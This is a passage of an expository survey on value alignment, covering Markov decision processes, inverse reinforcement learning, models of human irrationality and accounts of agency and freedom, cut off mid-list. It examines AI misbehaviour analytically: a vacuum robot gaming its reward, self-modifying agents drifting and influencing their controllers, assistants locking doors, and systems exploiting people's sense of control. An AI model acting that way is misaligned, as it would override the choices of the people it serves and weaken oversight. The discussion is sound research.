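# Bounded rationality and human agency in value alignment for sequential decision makers

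## Decisions over time and the problem of serving another person's goals

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. It takes a particular form when the system is a sequential decision maker, an agent whose actions change the situation in which it and others act later. A program that runs someone's calendar for a year is a sequential decision maker, unlike one that labels a photograph and stops, because the meetings it accepts in March limit what its user can do in April.

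Bounded rationality is choice limited by information, computation, time or skill, so people's behaviour is an imperfect guide to their goals. Human agency is a person's real ability to form goals and achieve them. A system can reduce this ability even while doing what the person asked. Some researchers conclude that an AI system should protect this ability whatever the person's goals are, not merely serve the goals it infers. Stating this proposal precisely requires some decision theory.

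### Markov decision processes

The standard model of decisions over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it by five components. The first two are a set of states, which are the situations the decision maker can face, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $r(s, a)$ gives the payoff for that step. A discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much a payoff one step later counts relative to the same payoff now.

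Under the Markov condition, what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. The chapter also proposes the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

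A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward of an agent that starts there and follows the policy from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

The quantity $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the same sum for an agent that first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whatever the policy recommends, and then follows the policy. It measures the value of a particular action in a state, while V measures the value of the state itself.

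Take a farmer with one apple tree. Each year the farmer can pick the fruit, worth 1, and leave the tree standing, or fell it for firewood worth 5, after which it yields nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, picking every year is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, so felling is a mistake. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the same fruit is worth only 2 and the farmer should fetch the axe. (The two plans break even at $\gamma = 0.8$.)

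Now suppose that the farmer tosses a coin every year to decide. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the value of the standing tree solves $V = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.9V)$, which gives about 5.5, a little over half its value under the best policy. An MDP of this kind always has a policy that is best from every state, and one can calculate the value of a state under that policy or under the one a person actually follows. Proposed measures of agency differ in which of the two policies they are based on.

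The tree also shows why acting over time differs from making a single choice. If this year were the only year, the best action would be the one with the highest immediate reward, and felling gives five times the reward of picking. But felling also removes every later decision about the tree. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states more generally that an agent that maximises immediate reward can reduce its access to future rewards. A farmer who fells the tree bears that loss, but when an assistant fells it, the owner loses the future options, even if the owner was cold that evening and grateful for the help.

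Rewards can express fine degrees of better and worse, but a cruder notion is enough for many purposes. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) define a goal simply as a set of states, which a person attains when the world enters any state in the set. For example, the goal "to have a cup of tea" is the set of all states in which the tea is made.

This makes some specification errors easy to picture. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) imagine a household robot that is asked for tea and uses the nearest leaves, which turn out to be poor ones from the bottom of a cupboard. The user wanted good tea but did not think to say so. The stated goal included more states than the user wanted, and the robot reached one of the unwanted states.

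### Inferring the person's goals, and doing without them

The usual approach to alignment treats a person's wishes as a reward function and has the system maximise it. Somebody can write the function down, but it is easy to get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up. The alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. A key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour. The method therefore needs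 a further rule for choosing among reward functions, and in its classical form it assumes that the person acts optimally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the problem as a two-player game, which later work calls an assistance game. The person and the robot act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, which depends on a parameter that only the person knows. The robot tries to maximise this reward, starting with a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values and updating it as the person acts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, and an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at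 0.49. Without the robot, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that treats this as ordinary expert behaviour, and initially considered every degree of preference equally likely, will then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but a robot that interprets the choice as near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50. Classical inverse reinforcement learning excludes this kind of teaching because it assumes that people act as if no robot were there.

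Assistance games can work at some scale when there is a definite goal to infer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There were more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, while earlier work had dealt with fewer than 20. A simulated builder working alone completed about 71% of a house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the builder completed 80% and placed or broke 158. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. But each round had one plan, which was fixed from the start and visible to the builder. In other settings, people may act against their stated goals, not know their goals, or change them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives these as reasons to look for a form of help that does not depend on inferring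 people's goals.

The alternative is to keep the person able to pursue whatever goal they have. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains an assistant to increase the influence of the person's actions on what happens afterwards, for example by moving an obstacle out of their way. Heitzig and Potham's system considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, without forming a belief about which is the actual one, and acts to keep people able to attain many of them. They call such an approach goal-agnostic.

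Heitzig and Potham's system still depends on a model of how people would behave if they had each goal and a model of how the world responds, and either could be wrong. Their working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic system would be useful as well as safe. They support it with proofs and toy cases but have not yet tested it on people. They also describe a middle course between a pure assistant and a system that only empowers people, in which the assistant learns how likely each goal is and weights the goals accordingly.

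### A person choosing a room

We can compare these ideas using a small example. A person in a hall will soon enter one of three rooms and stay there. Rooms A and B are open, but an object too heavy for the person to move blocks the door to room C. The assistant acts once, before the person chooses, and does not know for certain which room the person wants. A state records where the person is and which rooms are open. The simplest goals are for the person to be in A, in B, or in C, and each goal is a set of states. The assistant has five options.

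| What the assistant does | Rooms the person can then choose |
|---|---|
| Waits | A or B |
| Clears C | A, B or C |
| Locks B and keeps the key | A |
| Carries the person to A | None (the person is already in A) |
| Opens more rooms | As many as twenty in all |

Waiting leaves the person as well placed as before, so nobody can accuse the assistant of interfering, but a person who wants C does not get it. Waiting also provides a natural baseline for measuring what the other four actions change.

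Clearing C brings a new goal within reach and takes nothing away, so it is the clearest case of help that requires no guess about what the person wants. An assistant that had settled on A as the person's goal would have no reason to clear C, and if it was wrong, the person would bear the consequences. The one serious worry is that somebody may have blocked C because of what it contains. Heitzig and Potham expect their kind of system to weigh such cases, and to give a person the means of self-harm only if it predicts that the person will most probably not use them that way.

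Locking B is bad for anyone who wanted B. It doesn't worsen the outcome for someone who wants A, and it may even help, because that person can no longer walk into B by mistake. The assistant holds the key and can reopen B at any time, so the lock rules out very little for the assistant, but the person now has to ask for access.

Carrying the person to A serves them well if A is the right room, but leaves them stuck if it is the wrong one. Ignoring the effort of walking and any wish for C, even an assistant that cares only about the inferred goal should carry the person only when its confidence in that goal is higher than the person's chance of picking the right door. That condition can hold when the assistant is well informed and the person is confused. The person then loses the choice itself, and a state that records only locations omits this loss because walking into A and being carried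 there end in the same state. Someone might well have the goal of entering by their own decision. To represent that goal, the state has to store how the person got there, and Mechergui and Sreedharan note that planners can build conditions on the route into the description of the final state.

Opening up to twenty rooms takes the idea of clearing C much further. More open doors can hardly hurt a person who never makes mistakes and has plenty of time. But real people misread signs and get tired, so someone who would easily have found A when B was the only other open room may end up in the wrong room when there are nineteen others. Opening more rooms makes more goals possible in principle but lowers the person's chance of achieving any particular one. Whether the last ten doors increase or reduce the person's power depends on how often that person makes mistakes.

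## What bounded rationality is, and why it hides people's goals

A person facing twenty doors may stop at the first acceptable room, misread a sign, or plan carefully from a false belief. Each of these mistakes has its own model. The choice of model affects both what an observer predicts the person will do next and what the observer should conclude about the person's goals from past actions.

### Satisficing and bounded optimality

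In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) proposed a model of rational choice for organisms with limited computational ability. In the version published in 1955, he contrasted this model with the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his situation well, has stable preferences and can calculate which available action ranks highest on them. In Simon's alternative, called satisficing, a person sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it.

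Suppose a person would value room A at 6 and room B at 9, but will settle for any room worth at least 5. If A's door is nearer, the person looks into A first and stays there. An observer who assumes that people pick the best option will conclude that this person prefers A, but would conclude that the person prefers B if B's door were nearer.

Satisficing describes many real decision makers, but it does not explain in general how a limited agent ought to decide. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) looks for such an account and compares four standards. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility at every instant, which is impossible in any non-trivial environment because calculation takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started calculating. A chess program of this kind picks the right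 move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. A metalevel rational agent chooses the best combination of calculation and action, but working out which calculation to do also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to whole programs. Let $L_M$ be the set of programs that a machine $M$ can run, and let $V(l, M, E)$ measure how well program $l$ performs on that machine in environment $E$. The bounded-optimal program is

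$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

Such a program can make a bad move in a particular position, as long as no other program for the same machine does better overall. Limits on reasoning or memory can also change behaviour in ways that look like different values. In the prisoners' dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated for a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited reasoning power defect every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that nearly full cooperation becomes a stable outcome when the players have limited memory. An observer who overestimated the players' memory might think that they cared about each other.

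### Noise: Boltzmann choice and random slips

Work on reward inference mostly uses a simpler model, Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the action's value under the best policy. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person finds the best action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the best one.

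In the room example, let the room the person wants be worth 1 and every other room 0. With $k$ open rooms and $\beta = 2$, the chance of entering the right one is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + k - 1}$$

An older and cruder model has the person take the best action with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and otherwise pick at random from all $k$ actions, including the best. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule epsilon-greedy. The success rate is $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/k$, so when two rooms are open, the two models give the same success rate if $\varepsilon$ is 0.24.

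| Open rooms | Success, Boltzmann with β = 2 | Success, random slips with ε = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

Under Boltzmann choice, every extra door adds to the total weight on wrong answers, so the person would need a $\beta$ of about 4.9 to do as well with twenty rooms as with two. A person who slips does so at a fixed rate, however many doors there are. An observer who had only seen the person choose between A and B could not tell which column applies, and the two columns support very different decisions about opening the other rooms.

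The models also make different predictions about serious mistakes. Suppose two rooms are open and the wrong one is dangerous, worth −3 instead of 0. The Boltzmann chooser now enters it about once in 3,000 tries, while the epsilon-greedy chooser still enters it 12% of the time. Real people are probably in between, since they take more care when the stakes are high but sometimes still press the wrong pedal when driving.

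Boltzmann rationality is a slightly odd account of human limits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person who chose with these probabilities would need a perfect estimate of every action's value. The model therefore describes someone who calculates perfectly but acts unreliably. It also makes reliability indistinguishable from strength of feeling, because behaviour depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward. Someone with $\beta = 2$ who values a room at 1 acts the same as someone with $\beta = 1$ who values it at 2.

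### Errors with a direction

Many human errors are systematic. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

One systematic bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away is valued at $1/(1 + cd)$ of what it would be worth today, with $c$ a constant. With $c = 1$, a person prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, which is valued at only 55. But the same person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, because the first is valued at 3.44 and the second at 3.23. The person plans to wait for the larger sum but, when day 30 comes, takes the smaller one. An agent with an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$ never reverses its preference as the dates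 get closer, because each extra day of waiting multiplies the value by the same number.

Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hyperbolic discounter by whether they foresee that their preferences will reverse. In their example, Alice is naive. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Neither path would make sense for a perfect planner. If Alice had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer to where she started.

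False beliefs produce the same kind of error. A person who heads for a noodle shop without knowing it has closed may end up at the cafe, which was never the goal. In the room example, someone who wrongly believes B is locked will enter A every time.

Random slips matter less as observations accumulate, because a person still chooses the option they want more often than any other. More observations do not correct for a systematic bias. The person who thinks B is locked will never choose it, so a naive observer will only become more confident that the person prefers A.

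### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that a person's biases and goals cannot be inferred together from behaviour alone, however much data is available. The paper describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's skill and bias. It assumes the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy $\pi$ in every situation. A pair is compatible with the evidence if $p(R) = \pi$.

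For any policy and any reward function there is a compatible planner. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Some of the compatible pairs are quite different from one another. Consider a person who always walks into room A:

| Reward function | Planner | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| A is best | Always picks the best action | Keep A open |
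| A is worst | Always picks the worst action | Lock A |
| All rooms are equal | Walks into A regardless | Nothing in particular |

The second row follows from the first by a general rule. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that acts on the negative of any reward function it is given, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same policy as $(p, R)$, because the two minus signs cancel. A planner that perfectly maximizes $R$ therefore behaves identically to one that perfectly minimizes $-R$.

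This goes beyond the older problem that many reward functions can fit the behaviour of an optimal agent. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and watching the agent in enough different environments can resolve the rest. More observation doesn't help with the new ambiguity, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy followed. Whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

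Preferring simple explanations is not enough to identify the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any compatible pair generates the policy $\pi$ in one short step, by applying $p$ to $R$, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program that produces the policy needs only a short addition to produce an absurd pair. One such pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always outputs $\pi$. Another combines a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does with a planner that greedily maximizes reward. These pairs are therefore among the simplest. The negated pair $(-p, -R)$ is also about as simple as $(p, R)$, since it adds only two minus signs.

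These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is qualitative, such as the amount of detail needed to explain why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. If the conjecture were false, the absurd pairs would lose much of their advantage, but simplicity would still fail to separate a person's goals from their exact opposite. A prior might favour one of the two by a few bits, but no observation could strengthen that preference.

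### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them.

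One way to infer a person's goals might be to look at how they decide as well as what they do. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting with great confidence, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by losing, and has read his confidence as a sign that he will win. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether her reasoning relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But the observer would need to know which processes in Alice's brain represent the cards, so the problem of inferring her goals partly becomes one of interpreting her brain.

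Evans and colleagues wrote the biases into the model more directly. Their program considers many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, noise and discounting, and works out which of them would probably have acted as observed. In one test, a person chose a doughnut shop in two episodes out of three and the vegetarian cafe in the other. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person preferred doughnuts, but theirs gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. Of 50 human judges shown the same episodes, 54% agreed, which is weak support because the stated margin of 7 points includes an even split. A larger experiment gave clearer results. Its 120 participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's, though the experimenters had first shown them evidence of a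 preference for the cafe. Both experiments test whether the program agrees with human judges, who could share a mistaken assumption.

The drawback of an explicit bias model is that someone has to choose the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that instead attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they could do it again.

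Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. Because of the impossibility result, they still had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. They simulated people with different biases in 14-by-14 grid worlds where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They trained a neural network that can represent planning procedures to imitate each simulated person, then searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour. They scored the inferred rewards by the true reward a perfect planner earns when it pursues them, as a percentage of the maximum.

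| Simulated person | Assumed perfect | Assumed Boltzmann | Planner learned, some goals known | Planner learned, no goals known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Boltzmann chooser | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter, with Boltzmann noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all twelve types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

The worst results come from assuming that a noisy person plans perfectly. A perfect planner never takes a step by accident, so the method presumably has to treat every slip as something the person wanted. The opposite error, assuming noise where there is none, hurts the results much less.

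Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption, but the network only approximates a planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact model for the simulated person who plans perfectly, the score rose from about 87% to 98.1%. They concluded that the loss from approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That seems too pessimistic in general, because an exact model helps greatly only when it matches the person. The same exact planner averaged 71.9% over all twelve types and scored 8.7% on the Boltzmann chooser.

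The version with no known goals first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted it to the simulated person. Without that first step, its average score fell to between −4% and 3%. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this drop, since the method needed the assumption that people are nearly rational to tell high rewards from low ones. The experiment used only simulated people, and Shah and colleagues note that real people may have different biases in different tasks.

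### What a wrong model of error does to inference

Later theory helps explain the pattern in these numbers. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Skalse and Abate's result that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. It also describes an important exception, which is that with enough data, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the right set of best policies as long as the person's most frequent action is the best one. In the room example, an observer could therefore treat an epsilon-greedy person as a Boltzmann chooser and still learn which room they want. The observer would only be wrong about how well the person copes with twenty doors. The exception doesn't cover someone who always gives in at the doughnut shop or who believes that B is locked, because their most frequent action isn't the best one.

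*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that outside very narrow domains nobody will completely eliminate errors in behavioural models. The practical question is therefore which errors are tolerable, and the paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this in each of several standard models.

Irrationality can even make people's preferences easier to infer, if the observer understands it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about their preferences. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Getting better at a task can similarly hide preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* finds that when people are still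 learning to act well, their steady improvement towards the best choice does not generally reveal how they rank the options they reject. Boltzmann choosers do reveal that ranking, because they take a slightly bad option more often than a terrible one.

Language models give the problem a practical form. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict the comparisons and the language model learns to score well on it. As Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, explain, the usual method is Boltzmann choice between two options with the same $\beta$ for every comparison:

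$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The Boltzmann model treats every departure from the best choice under the true reward as random noise. Suppose three people in four fall for a fallacy. The reward that best fits their answers is then higher for the fallacious response than for the correct one by $\ln 3 / \beta$, or about 1.1 when $\beta = 1$. Collecting more answers from the same population makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

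Horter and colleagues lower $\beta$ for individual comparisons that look biased. A language model estimates the probability that a person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and a formula converts a high probability into a $\beta$ near 0 and a low one into a $\beta$ near 1. At $\beta = 0$, the equation above gives a choice probability of one half whatever the rewards are, so the comparison has no influence. Because the estimate depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, the method keeps the evidence from people who answer a misleading question correctly.

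They tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke bias, one with 205 items covering eight biases and the other with 30,000 items covering thirty (they excluded stereotyping). They built the training data so that the biased answer won three times out of four, without collecting new human judgements. Models trained with their method chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained the ordinary way, and the method did not harm performance on unrelated tasks.

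That is useful progress, but it depends on questions with right answers. Anyone who thinks a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller is wrong, but there is no comparable right answer about which room someone should want. Even with right answers available, the language model sometimes got the direction wrong for a whole category of bias, and Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per bias to find these cases and reverse the sign. The labels supplied information that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone cannot provide.

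### The assistant is bounded too

So far the observer has been free of human failings, but a real assistant also has limited information and skill. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure the shortfall at each step as the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken, using the true values in the deployment environment. They trace the gap between training and deployment to changes in the environment and to the limits of what the system learned from its training episodes. They also stress that a system could learn the right values perfectly and still fail to act on them.

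An assistant can be wrong about the situation in which it observes people. In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds that more preference comparisons reduce statistical error but do not remove the effect of a fixed error in the system's beliefs about the state. An assistant's estimate of how someone weighs the evidence can also be correct at first and become inaccurate as that person learns, as *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) shows.

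A further risk arises if the assistant can change itself. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that this is harmless for a perfectly rational agent, which has no reason to turn itself into something that pursues its goals less well. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) worked out the worst-case loss from each of four imperfections in rationality, measured as the future value that the agent fails to obtain from a given step onwards. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, so the most an agent can obtain is $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the size of an error, not the frequency of slips as before. The first three rows of the last column use $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the most an agent can obtain in those rows is 10.

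| Imperfection | Worst-case loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions up to ε worse than the best | $\min\left(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\ 1/(1-\gamma)\right)$ at step $t$ | 0.01 at first, all 10 by step 67 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 |
| Predicted probabilities wrong by up to ε | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | 1.65 |
| Discounts too steeply, at $\gamma$ when $\gamma^{*}$ is right | about $(2\gamma^{*h} - 1)/(1-\gamma^{*})$ | about 87 out of 100, for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma^{*} = 0.99$ |

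In the last row, $h$ is the delay, in steps, at which the agent values a reward half as much as an immediate one. It is about 6.6 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent is roughly indifferent between full reward for $h$ steps then nothing, and nothing for $h$ steps then full reward forever. With the right discount factor, the second option is far better.

Only the loss in the first row grows with time, because an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ counts a loss at step $t$ as only $\gamma^{t-1}$ of its size. A self-modification that will lose 5 units at step 60 looks like a loss of about 0.01 at the start, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size may accept it. The modified agent then behaves badly at step 60. Heavier discounting speeds this up, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ the agent can lose everything by step 9. An agent that optimises perfectly from slightly wrong knowledge does not deteriorate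 in this way, because it never accepts a change that it judges to be worse.

These are worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate like this. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and that no operator can step in to correct it. But they count indirect routes as self-modification, including an agent's influence on the people who control it, so the result also covers systems that don't rewrite their own code.

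The constant loss in the second row is reassuring if an assistant has inferred a person's goals almost correctly. But the bound is small only if $\varepsilon$ is small in every situation, which the person's behaviour alone cannot guarantee. If the assistant has the person's goals exactly backwards, $\varepsilon$ can be 1, and the bound is then twice the maximum possible loss.

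## What human agency is, and how it differs from welfare and the feeling of control

Behaviour alone does not reveal what people want, but an assistant could still protect their ability to pursue it. To do so, it needs an account of what that ability is. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied several things called freedom or agency, and a person can have some of them without the others.

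### Getting what one wants

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. On one common account, it consists in having one's preferences satisfied, so a person who wants room A and ends up there has lost no welfare. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that most alignment work assumes something similar. They object that people construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values, and that these preferences change and conflict across contexts. This makes it unclear which preferences an AI system should satisfy.

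Preference satisfaction also doesn't account for how the result came about. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) imagines Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Her society may have ruled out civil engineering, which she preferred, as unsuitable for women. Or a village chieftain may have pressed her to adopt his preferences, or an official may have made the choice for her. Foster argues that these facts could reasonably change our evaluation even if Jill would have chosen teaching anyway. In the hall, an assistant could likewise lock B, talk the person out of wanting B, or carry the person to A.

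People can also exercise agency in ways that reduce their welfare. A hunger striker gives up health and comfort for a political goal. Force-feeding the striker would improve their health and comfort but take away their control over that goal.

### Autonomy and the sense of agency

Autonomy means governing oneself by reasons one endorses. A daily smoker who wishes to quit lacks autonomy in one respect, even though nobody limits their options and every cigarette satisfies a craving. A prisoner with very few options may still spend each day according to values they hold on reflection.

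Endorsement is hard to test, because whatever shaped a person's wishes may also have shaped the judgement they use to review those wishes. If the chieftain is persuasive enough, Jill will approve of her preference for teaching. We could ask whether she would still approve if she knew where the preference came from. But everyone's wishes have outside causes, so an account of autonomy also has to distinguish acceptable influences, such as a good argument, from unacceptable ones.

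Human agency is different from the sense of agency that psychologists study, which is the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this experience can misrepresent what caused an event, and that AI systems could learn to exploit its errors. Suppose the hall has a button beside each door, but the buttons aren't connected to anything. The assistant decides to open B, talks the person into pressing B's button and then opens the door. The person feels in control but had no influence over which door opened.

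People can also have control without feeling that they do. Someone whose letter changes an official's decision may never learn that it did. Asking people whether they feel in control is therefore a poor way to measure agency, though feeling helpless is bad in itself.

Mitelut and colleagues describe agency as the capacity to be an effective actor in the world, and they also propose a formal definition. They argue that being effective requires the ability both to change things and to predict correctly what one's actions will do. For example, a person who can open every door but has no idea what lies behind any of them can change things but can't predict the results.

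### Open doors and doorkeepers

Option-freedom concerns what a person could do, regardless of what they choose or how they feel about it. *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit, 2009) starts from a disagreement between Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. Hobbes thought a locked door makes people unfree only if they want to go through it, while Berlin thought freedom requires all the relevant doors to be open, including those a person never tries.

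Pettit expresses the difference in probabilities. Let $P(A)$ be the chance that the person chooses A, and let $P(I_A)$ be the chance that somebody would interfere if they did. On Hobbes's view, a person is more likely to be free the lower this sum is:

$$P(A)\,P(I_A) + P(B)\,P(I_B)$$

Suppose somebody has locked room B. For a person who tries each room half the time, the sum is 0.5. If that person stops wanting B and always chooses A, the sum falls to 0 although B is still locked. Berlin rejected this result because it would allow prisoners to free themselves by giving up the wish to leave. On his view, a person is free only if $P(I_A)$ and $P(I_B)$ are both low, whatever the person chooses.

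Pettit thinks Berlin should have gone further. If an assistant keeps the key to B but always opens the door on request, every door is open in practice, but only because the assistant is friendly. If that were enough for freedom, people could free themselves from a hostile doorkeeper by flattery, which Pettit finds just as absurd as freeing oneself by wanting less. He concludes that freedom requires non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere at will and with impunity.

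For a person to be free in Pettit's sense, the probability of interference must therefore stay low even if the assistant acting as doorkeeper turns hostile. If the assistant has a 1% chance of turning hostile, and would certainly lock door B if it did, the overall probability of interference is 1%. Berlin might accept that, but the person is not free in Pettit's sense, because the probability of interference given hostility is 100%. Giving the person a second key would solve the problem.

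Goldwater replies that the supposed cases of domination without interference do involve interference, so a theory of non-interference can explain them. That may be right about the concept of freedom, but a practical problem remains for measuring agency. A measure based on a forecast of what the assistant will actually do gives the highest score even when a friendly assistant has been given the power to interfere. Pettit's condition is also very demanding for AI systems, since a sufficiently capable system could interfere a great deal if it turned hostile, whether or not anyone had given it that power.

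### Why counting options is not enough

Berlin also wrote that the extent of people's freedom depends on how many doors are open to them, how open the doors are and where they lead. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed what happens if a ranking of sets of options follows three plausible axioms:

- Any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only enter A is exactly as free as someone who can only enter B.
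- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how the sets rank against each other.

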